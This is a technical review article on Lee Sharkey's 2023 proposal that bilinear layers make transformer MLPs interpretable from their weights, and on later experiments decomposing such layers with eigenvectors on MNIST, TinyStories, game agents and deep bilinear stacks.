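# Lee Sharkey's 2023 proposal for bilinear layers in interpretability research, and how it fared

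## The 2023 note: the problem, the layer and the mathematical argument

A bilinear layer is a component of a neural network that applies two different matrices to its input and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Lee Sharkey argued in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) that language models with such layers would be easier to understand than the usual kind. Sharkey, who then worked for the AI safety company Conjecture, posted the note on the forum LessWrong on 8 May 2023. The note is short and theoretical, with no experiments.

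The note belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by looking inside it. Anyone who has the model can read its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers each layer produces when the model runs on an input), but these numbers are hard to interpret.

### The part of the transformer that resisted analysis

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through alternating attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers transform each token's vector separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and a final matrix turns that total into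 a score for each possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how much one can learn from a model's weights when the algebra is tractable. With the attention strengths between tokens held fixed, an attention layer is a linear map. A stack of these layers can be expanded into a sum, in which each term describes one route from the input tokens to the output scores. Studying the routes one at a time in two-layer models led the team to induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

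Their models had no MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness of the work. The obstacle was the activation function, a nonlinear function that a standard MLP layer applies to each number in a vector. The best known is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The models the team had in mind used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0. So the expansion into separate routes stops at the first MLP layer.

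That left the option of studying neurons, the individual entries of the vector that comes out of the activation function. This worked poorly because most neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation in which a network represents features, meaning recognisable properties of the input, as directions in the space of activations. These directions need not line up with neurons. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has neurons if it lets the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. In the simplest demonstration, a model had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were active all the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the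 rest. When they were active only rarely, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. A ReLU reduces this interference by setting faint signals to zero, so the function that makes the algebra difficult also makes superposition easier.

The number of features matters for safety work. A claim such as "this model has no circuit for deliberate deception" covers everything in the model, and Elhage and colleagues saw a complete list of features as the most promising way to support it. They also raised the possibility that the number of features grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which would make the list impossible to finish, though nobody had observed such growth in a real network.

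Most researchers who took up the problem left the network as it was and trained a second, smaller one on its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of a wider group of methods called dictionary learning, expands a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers and reconstructs the vector from that list. A penalty keeps most of the list at zero, and each entry is a candidate feature. Sharkey had helped to start this line of work with Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from December 2022, which used a single-layer autoencoder of this type to recover the known features of artificial data.

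*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that SAEs get similar scores on the usual quality measures whether the transformer is trained or has random weights, so a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, so single neurons may be a better unit of analysis than people believed when Sharkey wrote. Neither result makes activation functions easier to analyse algebraically.

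### Three versions of the layer

In one notation throughout, with x for the input vector, W and V for input matrices, P for the output matrix and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the layers are:

- ReLU layer: P ReLU(Wx)
- SwiGLU layer: P (Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx)
- Bilinear layer: P (Wx ⊙ Vx)

Swish, another smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with z. SwiGLU is common in current language models, and a bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the Swish. The idea predates transformers. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) traces it through a 2016 paper by Dauphin and colleagues to work by Mnih and Hinton in 2007. He found that transformers with bilinear layers predicted text better than those with ReLU and slightly worse than those with SwiGLU. That result made the proposal appealing because many architectures that are easy to analyse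 are useless in practice, while this one seemed to sacrifice little performance.

### From two matrices to a table of pairs

The central derivation takes a few lines. Call the a-th entry of the hidden vector g_a. It is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs:

g_a = (Σ_i w_ai x_i) (Σ_j v_aj x_j) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ai v_aj x_i x_j

Now define b_aij = w_ai v_aj. The numbers b_aij form a three-way array, the bilinear tensor, with one index for the output and two for the inputs, and the layer becomes

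g_a = Σ_i Σ_j b_aij x_i x_j

Each entry b_aij gives how strongly the product of inputs i and j contributes to output a. The output matrix P only takes weighted sums of these entries, so one can multiply it into the tensor in advance. Sharkey writes this with tensor products. The index form here follows *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), the first large experimental follow-up, which Sharkey co-authored.

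Pearce and colleagues add two observations that later work relies on. First, fixing an output direction reduces the tensor to a square matrix, which they call an interaction matrix, with one entry for each pair of inputs. Second, because x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, the output depends only on the sum of b_aij and b_aji, so one can replace both with their average and work with a symmetric matrix.

The tensor holds no information beyond the weights, but spreads it over far more numbers. At the width of the models that Shazeer tested (768 inputs and outputs, 2,048 hidden entries), the three matrices of a bilinear layer contain about 4.7 million weights, while the tensor with P multiplied in has about 227 million distinct entries. The advantage is that each entry's meaning does not depend on the input.

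The step from raw inputs to features is short. Suppose the input is a sum of feature directions d_1, d_2 and so on, with strengths c_1, c_2 and so on. Then

Wx ⊙ Vx = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j (W d_i ⊙ V d_j)

With two active features, the output has one term for each feature paired with itself and two for the features paired with each other (one for each order). With ten, there are 55 distinct pairs, counting each feature's pair with itself. The output is always a sum over pairs, and one can calculate each pair's contribution without knowing what else is in the input. Sharkey calls such a layer "additively pairwise nonlinear" and places it between a linear layer, in which features do not interact, and a fully nonlinear one, in which each feature's contribution may depend on all the others together.

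### Two small cases

For example, a bilinear layer with two inputs and one hidden entry might have weights w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). One branch then computes x1, the other computes x2, and the layer outputs their product, x1·x2. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the layer is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The layer's tensor has a single nonzero entry, for the pair (1, 2), and that entry completely describes the layer.

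Compare a single ReLU neuron with three inputs, f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3), again on zeros and ones. When x3 is 0, x1 and x2 do not interact: each alone gives 1 and both together give 2. When x3 is 1, each of them alone gives 0 and both together give 1, so now they behave like an AND gate. The relation between the first two inputs depends on the third, and no table of pairs can record that. Inclusion-exclusion puts a number on it. Start from the value with all three inputs on, subtract the values with two on, add those with one on and subtract the value with none:

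1 − (2 + 0 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 1

For a bilinear layer this number is 0 for any weights, because every term in the layer's output involves at most two inputs and the alternating sum cancels all such terms. The nearest bilinear counterpart of the neuron has w = v = (1, 1, −1) and computes (x1 + x2 − x3)². Its alternating sum is 1 − (4 + 0 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 0. Bias terms do not change this, since they only add constants and terms in a single input.

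A real ReLU neuron has hundreds of inputs, so its output can depend on interactions among any number of them. Pearce and colleagues cite these higher-order interactions as a reason standard MLP layers are hard to trace.

### The modifier vector

Sharkey also put the contrast in a second way, meant to explain how a layer builds new features. One can write any standard layer as a linear map followed by a correction, σ(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx, where σ is the activation function and m(x) is the "modifier vector". The linear part supplies default output features, and the modifier reshapes them into the features that the layer produces. For ReLU, the modifier consists of ones and zeros, which either keep a neuron's value or set it to zero. To understand why the layer built one feature and not another, one would have to understand how the input determines the modifier.

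For a general activation function σ, the only formula for the modifier is σ's output divided by its input. Sharkey objects that this is circular, because it uses the result of the nonlinear computation to explain that computation, and concludes that feature construction in standard MLPs is "non-decomposable". In a bilinear layer, the modifier is Wx, which acts on the default features in Vx. Wx is linear in the input, so each input feature contributes to it separately.

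The charge of circularity seems a little too strong for ReLU, because the modifier depends only on whether each entry of Wx is positive, and Wx is a linear function that one can compute without applying the activation function. But whether a sum is positive depends on all its terms at once, so there is no general way to say how much one feature contributed to an entry's sign. This is the same three-way interaction as in the previous example, and it is enough for the argument.

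The argument also rests on a larger assumption, that people can understand linear maps of almost any size, at least after enough work on the largest coefficients. Sharkey remarks that otherwise interpretability would be doomed even for large linear regressions. The assumption is reasonable as a working rule, but the argument depends heavily on it. For a dictionary of 10,000 features, the table of pairs has about 50 million entries for every output, and there is no mathematical guarantee that most of them are negligible. Only studying trained networks can show whether training produces tensors with a few large entries or with millions of middling ones.

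Sharkey suggested starting by looking at the largest entries of the tensor, applying a decomposition that extracts its most influential components, or finding the default features that a given input feature modifies most. He admitted that the choice of default features is somewhat arbitrary, because a linear map does not single out any set of directions. Candidates included the singular vectors of the matrix and, perhaps better, directions that are as statistically independent as possible on real data. In a footnote, he also proposed an experiment. If training kept Wx small and added 1 to every entry, the modifier would change the default features only slightly, and a researcher could vary the permitted size of that change to measure how much of a network's performance comes from superposition.

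### Bilinear layers inside a transformer

The most ambitious piece of mathematics in the note extends the 2021 framework to a one-layer transformer that has both attention and an MLP layer. When a token's vector arrives at the MLP layer, it is the sum of the token's own embedding (its initial vector) and whatever the attention heads have brought over from the tokens they attend to. Both branches of the bilinear layer receive this whole sum. Multiplying out gives four kinds of path:

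- The token's own embedding enters both branches, and no attention head takes part.
- A head supplies the W branch, while the token's own embedding enters the V branch.
- The token's own embedding enters the W branch, while a head supplies the V branch.
- Heads supply both branches, either the same head twice or two different ones.

A path in which a head feeds one branch and the token feeds the other could, for instance, detect the phrase "New York". The head copies "New" from the previous position, "York" arrives directly, and the product is large only when both are present. With 12 heads, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms across the four kinds. The full model also has the paths that bypass the MLP layer, which Elhage and colleagues had already described.

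Sharkey calls the result a "linearized" expression, but the layer is quadratic in x, so doubling the input quadruples the output. It is linear only in one copy of x when the other is held fixed. The attention patterns still come from softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The expansion takes these patterns as given, as the 2021 framework did. It also omits layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector that practical transformers apply before their layers and that Elhage and colleagues had also set aside. The note covers only one layer; the number of terms grows quickly with depth, and expressions for two or more layers are "left as lengthy exercises for the reader".

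### What Sharkey expected, and how firmly

The introduction and the conclusion of the note name several things that bilinear layers might make possible. Put in order, they are these.

1. **Formal analysis of capable models.** Researchers would have explicit expressions for transformers that perform well and contain both attention and MLP layers, and could study large language models of this type mathematically.
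2. **Discovery of new circuits.** The expressions might reveal features and mechanisms in models with MLP layers, as the 2021 framework had revealed induction heads in models without them.
3. **Comparison and prediction from weights.** Researchers might compare the structure of circuits in different models more directly, and infer how a model will behave without necessarily running it.
4. **Analysis of learning dynamics.** Bilinear networks might allow the kind of mathematics that Saxe and colleagues had applied in 2013 to deep linear networks, whose training they could solve exactly. The hope was to predict dangerous behaviours before they emerge.
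5. **Understanding many features through few primitives.** If a model has exponentially many features, one might still understand the process that builds them from a smaller set. The analogy, which Sharkey takes from Chris Olah, is with a computer program: its possible inputs are far too many to list, but a person who understands the code can fairly claim to understand what it does with them.

Sharkey described the last of these as the most speculative, and used "may", "might" and "hope" in writing about all five. The note already partly met the expectation of formal analysis by giving an exact formula for a one-layer model. But the idea of understanding countless features through a few primitives required trained tensors to have a simple structure, and in May 2023 there was no evidence for or against that.

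Sharkey states two doubts in the note. The first is about performance in larger models. He put the models in Shazeer's comparison at about 120 million parameters and knew of no test at larger scales. (The dimensions Shazeer lists, twelve encoder and twelve decoder layers of width 768, give a total nearer 200 million, which is still tiny for a language model.) The second doubt is whether anyone could tell useful stories about how features are constructed in terms of modifiers and default features. Sharkey called this "ultimately an empirical question" and left it for future work.

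On 23 May 2023, two weeks after the note, Sharkey published a second post, *‘Fundamental’ vs ‘applied’ mechanistic interpretability research*, which set the goal of "comprehensive interpretability", meaning the ability to identify every representation and circuit in a network. A reader asked that spring how likely bilinear layers and dictionary learning were to lead there. Sharkey was "not confident at all!" about bilinear layers. They might help by making a network's structure more amenable to mathematics, but they had not yet produced any empirical successes. Dictionary learning, by contrast, was "one of my main bets". The reply appears in *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*. It does not contradict the note, since a layer can be much easier to analyse and still fall far short of comprehensive interpretability.

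## Experiments that read trained bilinear layers from their weights

Thirteen months after Sharkey's note, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) published the workshop paper *Weight-based Decomposition*. They had trained small bilinear networks on images and children's stories and looked for simple structure in the weights. Their longer paper with José Oramas and Sharkey followed in October 2024 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Both papers rely on eigendecomposition, a standard linear algebra operation that rewrites a table of pairs as a list of separate directions.

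### From a table of pairs to a ranked list

The method has five steps.

1. Choose an output direction u. In a digit classifier, this could be the direction that raises the score for "3".
2. Form the interaction matrix Q for that direction. Each output coordinate has its own matrix of input pairs, and Q is their sum, weighted by the coordinates of u.
3. Keep only the symmetric part of Q.
4. Decompose it as Q = Σ_i λ_i v_i v_iᵀ. The eigenvectors v_i have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues λ_i give their strengths.
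5. Rank the eigenvectors by the absolute size of their eigenvalues.

The output in the chosen direction is then

Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

Each eigenvector contributes its own squared term, with no cross terms between different eigenvectors. The formula is exact if one keeps all the eigenvectors. Keeping only the top few gives the closest possible approximation to Q with that number of directions. So one can look at how quickly the eigenvalues shrink, which is simpler than examining millions of tensor entries.

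For the AND gate with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the symmetric matrix has 0.5 in both off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are +0.5, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −0.5, for (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore

0.5 · (x1 + x2)²/2 − 0.5 · (x1 − x2)²/2

For the input (1, 1) this gives 0.5 · 2 − 0.5 · 0 = 1, and for (1, 0) it gives 0.5 · 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0. A single active input activates both eigenvectors equally, so the two terms cancel. Neither eigenvector is one of the gate's inputs, and a reader has to look at both to recognise an AND.

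The matrix for a single hidden entry is built from only two vectors, w and v, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (w·v + |w||v|)/2 and (w·v − |w||v|)/2. Finding few large eigenvalues is therefore informative only when the output direction combines many hidden entries.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. The networks in both papers had a linear embedding, bilinear layers (usually just one), and a linear readout that gives a score for each digit. The readout provides ten natural output directions, one per digit, and the embedding makes it possible to draw every eigenvector as a picture.

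The eigenvalues shrank quickly. Pearce and colleagues reported in the workshop paper that ten eigenvectors per digit, out of 300 available dimensions, kept accuracy within 1% of the full model's. Many of the eigenvectors also made sense as pictures. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors in the October paper detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. On a similar dataset of clothing, the top eigenvectors pick out edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Across separately trained networks of the same size, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions), so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

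Some eigenvectors are misleading on their own. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels the positive one's contribution on these images, much as the two terms cancel in the AND gate.

Whether the pictures were readable also depended on how the researchers trained the network. Without regularisation (measures against overfitting), the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where there is rarely any ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed these artefacts. Pearce and colleagues report test accuracy of 97.6% without noise, 98.1% with moderate noise and 97.2% with the most, so networks that perform about equally well can differ greatly in how readable their weights are.

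The October paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. According to the main text, more noise lowers the number, but in an appendix's measurements, noise raises it and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowers it. The appendix is probably more reliable. If so, the low rank comes partly from weight decay, which was fairly strong in these experiments, and not only from the task.

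A harder test is to recover a rule that somebody else chose. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged interpretability researchers to work out how a network trained on MNIST images labelled them. The network labelled an image "true" if it resembled a particular 1 or that 1's negative, and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge using several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues, who needed neither the data nor the hint, took the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as their direction and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector shows the target image.

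However, they had trained a new bilinear network on the task, because their method does not work on the original one. The rule also suits the method unusually well, because an eigenvector's squared term is large for both a pattern and its negative, and the label depends on almost exactly that. The experiment shows that eigenvectors can reveal a computation that a bilinear layer performs naturally, which is a weaker result than solving the challenge as Casper set it.

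The researchers also used the weights to make the networks misclassify images. For each of a digit's ten strongest positive eigenvectors, they calculated a mask, an image that activates that eigenvector and none of the other nine. Adding the mask to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding a version with its pixels shuffled, and pushed the answers towards the chosen digit. For a network trained without regularisation, they could build an effective mask using only pixels near the edge. They made the masks without any further training or running the network. The masks' effects show that the eigenvectors causally affect the network's output, which pictures of the eigenvectors alone cannot establish.

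### From single words to a negation circuit

The analysis used on MNIST can also be applied to a one-layer language model, with directions that raise the scores of particular words in place of the digits. Pearce and colleagues tried this in the workshop paper with a 22-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. They first used the direction for "swim" and mostly found grammatical patterns that would fit any verb. After they subtracted the average direction for other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", one eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as the subject and another to water that nobody swims in, such as puddles and baths. The strongest positive eigenvector mixed the phrase "love to" with putting on clothes, perhaps because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

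These results were preliminary. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, a plain-language summary, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) described the work as mostly an attempt to show that the layers are interpretable, not yet a way to reach concrete findings.

In a deeper model, most layers write information for later layers to use, so word directions describe their output poorly. The October paper therefore trained SAEs on the MLP layers' inputs and outputs. One can then rewrite the bilinear tensor with SAE features as its inputs and outputs.

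The main example comes from a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. One output feature, called "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its strongest interactions are between features for negation and features that favour negative words. For example, where "bad" was likely to come next, a "not" makes "good" the more likely continuation. Neither kind of input feature interacts much with itself, so both have to be present to activate the output feature.

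This circuit is an AND gate, and its eigenvalues fit that description. Two are large, with similar sizes and opposite signs (0.62 and −0.66), and the rest are much smaller. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel, while adding a negation feature makes the positive effect stronger than the negative one. Together, the two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active. The second figure corresponds to about 58% of the variance, so the two eigenvectors leave much of the feature's activation unexplained. Pearce and colleagues state that they cherry-picked this circuit.

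They also tested whether other features are as simple, using this model and two others trained on web text. Those two have 162 million and 335 million parameters. In each model, they took a layer about two thirds of the way through and compared the activations of SAE features with approximations from a few eigenvectors. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which a feature is active. Correlations for inactive features are generally lower.

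This is the best evidence that trained tensors have the simple structure Sharkey's argument depends on, because nobody selected the features by hand. However, low rank makes a feature easier to study but doesn't guarantee that a person can understand it, and the paper explains only one circuit in detail. Its conclusion that reading weights is viable "even for large language models" goes well beyond its evidence from a model of 335 million parameters.

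### How much depends on the choice of directions

The eigendecomposition uses no data, but in deep models the output directions come from SAEs, which learn from data. An appendix to the October paper shows how much this matters. The researchers trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the last, and measured how well two eigenvectors approximated the SAEs' features.

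| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The second row measures how much of its performance the language model keeps when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The SAEs hardly improved on either standard measure, while the mean correlation more than tripled. The language model's weights were identical throughout, so "low rank" is a property of the layer and the dictionary together.

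Pearce and colleagues suggest that the SAEs go through a hidden transition as they approach convergence. It is plausible that longer training finds directions the layer really uses. If so, the correlation could become a useful test of SAE quality, which the usual scores measure badly. But the correlation was still rising when the experiment stopped, and a researcher with only the shortest-trained SAE would have concluded that the layer was complicated.

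*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a broader criticism, grouping the bilinear work with methods that start from a known behaviour and never produce "a global account of what the model contains". This is a little unfair, because the October paper also describes a way to start without chosen directions. The method flattens the tensor into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the output directions that matter most. On MNIST, the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, especially 5. But the researchers did not find the results more interpretable than the digit-by-digit ones, and they demonstrated the method only on MNIST, so the criticism still holds for language models.

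The same difficulty arose with game-playing agents. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) replaced the ReLUs in a network that learns to play simple video games with bilinear layers, including bilinear convolutions, which apply the same weights to every patch of an image. For a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to a network's activations) on 4,000 mazes to detect cheese at one location, and used the probe to choose output directions. The strongest positive and negative eigenvectors for the main direction together detected cheese.

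The team then removed eigenvectors to see which ones the agent needed. Keeping two for each output channel of the convolutions restored full performance, but this is weak evidence because each channel is a single hidden entry with at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two removes nothing. The result for the last hidden layer is more informative. The directions for the agent's actions had many sizeable eigenvalues, yet the agent still solved nearly all the mazes when the team kept only one eigenvector per action. Oozeer and colleagues nonetheless reported "significant challenges" in interpreting the network without data, and the inputs that most strongly activated an eigenvector usually did not help to explain it.

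### Right angles and mixed meanings

Eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other, but features in superposition generally are not. Suppose an output is the sum of two squared features, (d_1 · x)² + (d_2 · x)², where the directions d_1 and d_2 have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The matrix for this output has eigenvectors along d_1 + d_2, with eigenvalue 1.6, and d_1 − d_2, with eigenvalue 0.4. Neither is a feature, and ranking them by eigenvalue makes it look as if there is one important direction when there are two equally important ones. If the features are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane are equally valid eigenvectors.

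The squared term adds a second source of confusion, because one eigenvector can respond to one pattern with its positive part and to another with its negative part. In the workshop paper, an eigenvector for the digit 1 responds this way to 1s that slope differently. Pearce and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in language models, where any one input contains few of the possible features. They argued that if every MNIST digit occupied only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector would probably combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters.

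The October paper proposes applying dictionary learning to the tensor, which would remove the requirement of right angles. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) later took a related approach in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They trained autoencoders with quadratic features on the activations of Qwen 3.5, a standard language model, and used eigenvectors to study each feature's shape. This approach extends the mathematics to models without bilinear layers, but the features must again be learned from data.

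### Whether the layer has to be bilinear

Pearce and colleagues write that a circuit like the negation example would be harder to find in a conventional MLP. That may well be true, but they did not test it. Neither paper trains a bilinear and a conventional network on the same task and compares how interpretable they are, whether judged by people or by an agreed measure.

There is evidence that the bilinear layer is unnecessary, at least for MNIST. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) trained an ordinary ReLU network and calculated the quadratic function that best approximates it, assuming that its inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. This approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. It has interaction matrices like those of a bilinear layer, and one top eigenvector showed a recognisable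 3. Their simpler linear approximation was also informative about the original network, since removing four of its directions from the images cut the network's accuracy to below 50%.

The approximation is not guaranteed to be accurate elsewhere, whereas the decomposition of a bilinear layer is always exact. Belrose and Rigg note that their method is of little use when the best quadratic fit is poor, and that calculating a higher-degree fit is impractical for layers of realistic size. Still, the result weakens the MNIST experiments as evidence for bilinear layers, because an ordinary network trained on MNIST is already nearly quadratic.

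Abohwo and Mosen (2025) report a similar result in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*. They put a new activation function back on one branch of the layer, trained one-layer networks on MNIST and the clothing images, and analysed the weights as before. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of bilinear networks, and none fell below 0.5. The decomposition no longer reproduces such a layer exactly, but the eigenvectors still look similar when displayed as images.

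Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came closest to a matched comparison, though on artificial problems, in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on tasks with a known algebraic structure. In one task, the target was a sum of two products, the first using input blocks 1 and 2 and the second using blocks 2 and 3. Many neurons in the bilinear network did nothing, but the rest specialised in one product or the other, while most ReLU neurons mixed all three blocks. By deleting neurons, they could remove nearly all of the first product from the bilinear network and keep more than 90% of its performance on the second, whereas in the ReLU network both deteriorated together.

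Nema and colleagues also returned to the mathematics of learning that Sharkey had hoped to borrow from deep linear networks. If training takes infinitely small steps from small initial weights, and the error is the squared distance between the learned interaction matrix Q and a target matrix, then each independent component of Q grows towards its target strength without affecting the others. They give no guarantee that this holds outside these idealised conditions.

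The comparison favours the bilinear network, since a bilinear layer can represent a sum of products exactly and a ReLU layer has to approximate it. SwiGLU shared much of the advantage in the experiments that included it, so some of the benefit may come from the multiplication both layers use rather than from leaving out the activation function. Nema and colleagues restrict their claim to tasks with this kind of structure and do not extend it to perception or open-ended domains.

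## Attempts to understand whole networks of bilinear layers

A one-layer transformer is shallow enough to read as a whole, using the paths in Sharkey's expansion. In their June 2024 experiments on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues studied the paths in which an attention head brings an earlier token to the bilinear layer, where it is combined with the current token. For a given output token, they ranked these pairs of tokens by weight. For quotation marks, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head belonged to a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon. They found this pattern without running the model on any text.

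### Why depth is the hard case

A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of its inputs. A second layer multiplies pairs of those products, which gives products of four original inputs, and each further layer doubles the number. A stack of L bilinear layers is therefore a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, which is 4 for two layers and 64 for six. At a width of 512, one output of a single layer depends on 131,328 distinct pairs of inputs, while one output of a two-layer stack can depend on about 2.9 billion products of four inputs. Each coefficient still has an exact formula, but there are too many for anyone to look through.

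Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into a similar problem in unpublished work from 2022, in which it apparently tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different order. In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Logan Riggs (2026) expects that approach to fail on bilinear networks too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

Pearce and colleagues tried to keep the structure visible by repeating their eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of the second layer is a direction in the first layer's output, so one can use it as the output direction for a decomposition of the first layer. For two layers, the result is

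Σ_i λ_i (Σ_j μ_ij (v_ij · x)²)²

where the λ_i are the second layer's eigenvalues and the μ_ij are the first layer's. The calculation forms a tree, and two input features interact only where their branches join. Pearce and colleagues call a network in this form "decompiled". The tree has (width)^L first-layer eigenvectors for each output direction. With a width of 512, that makes about 262,000 for two layers and 1.8 × 10^16 for six.

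Pearce and colleagues decompiled a two-layer network trained on MNIST. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue (P) and one prominent negative eigenvalue (N). Because the second layer squares its inputs, P can only raise the digit's score and N can only lower it. For the digit 6, P's positive first-layer eigenvectors showed sharp strokes specific to a 6, while N's negative ones showed vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suggest that this helps the network reject images that merely resemble the digit. Such an image activates the vague shapes, so N lowers its score, whereas a real 6 activates the sharp strokes strongly enough to offset this.

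This hypothesis is plausible but incomplete. P's negative eigenvectors show vague shapes that are not 6s, and because of the squaring, these can also raise the score for 6. The hypothesis is also based on pictures of only a few eigenvectors, while a network with Pearce and colleagues' usual width of 300 has 90,000 per digit. They thought decompiling might help researchers study how small networks construct features, but probably would not scale to large models without improvements.

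### Treating the stack as a tree of small tensors

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to analyse a deep network without writing out its polynomial. Their χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers between a linear embedding and a linear readout, with a constant 1 appended to the inputs so the network can also use terms of lower degree. Each layer uses its input twice, once in each branch, so a three-layer network drawn out in full is a tree with one copy of the third layer, two of the second, four of the first and eight of the embedding. All copies of a layer are identical, so a computer needs to store and process each layer only once.

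Their algorithm has three steps.

1. Working from input to output, rewrite each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally scaled, and move the remainder into the next layer. This leaves the network's function unchanged.
2. Working back from the output, calculate how much each direction between two layers contributes to the tensor of the whole network, and rank the directions.
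3. Remove the directions at the bottom of the ranking.

The method's running time grows linearly rather than exponentially with depth, but it also grows with the fourth power of width. Doubling the width multiplies the running time by 16 and the memory by eight, and memory is the main bottleneck for wide models. There is a bound on how much the third step can change the network's tensor, but not yet on how much it can change the network's loss.

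Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that is harder than MNIST (a linear model gets only 23% right). Their three-layer network, with a width of 256, reached about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of its dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. They also compared the ranking with singular value decomposition applied to each layer separately. The table gives the effective number of directions at each point in the network, a count that is small when a few directions dominate.

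| Method | Into layer 1 | Into layer 2 | Into layer 3 | Into the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer separately | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

A layer that looks complicated by itself can be simple in the context of the network, because later layers don't use most of what it could produce.

The numbers for the first two layers are low because about 90% of the norm of their interaction matrices comes from multiplying features by the constant 1, which is a linear operation. Nearly all the multiplication of features by each other happens in the third layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the image as if the earlier layers were linear, and the strongest ones looked like typical digits. A negative eigenvector for 5 showed a stroke that would close the top and turn the digit into a 9. Individual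 predictions were less straightforward. For one 3 that looked much like a 9, the strongest feature favoured 9, and the network got the answer right only because many weaker features counted against 9.

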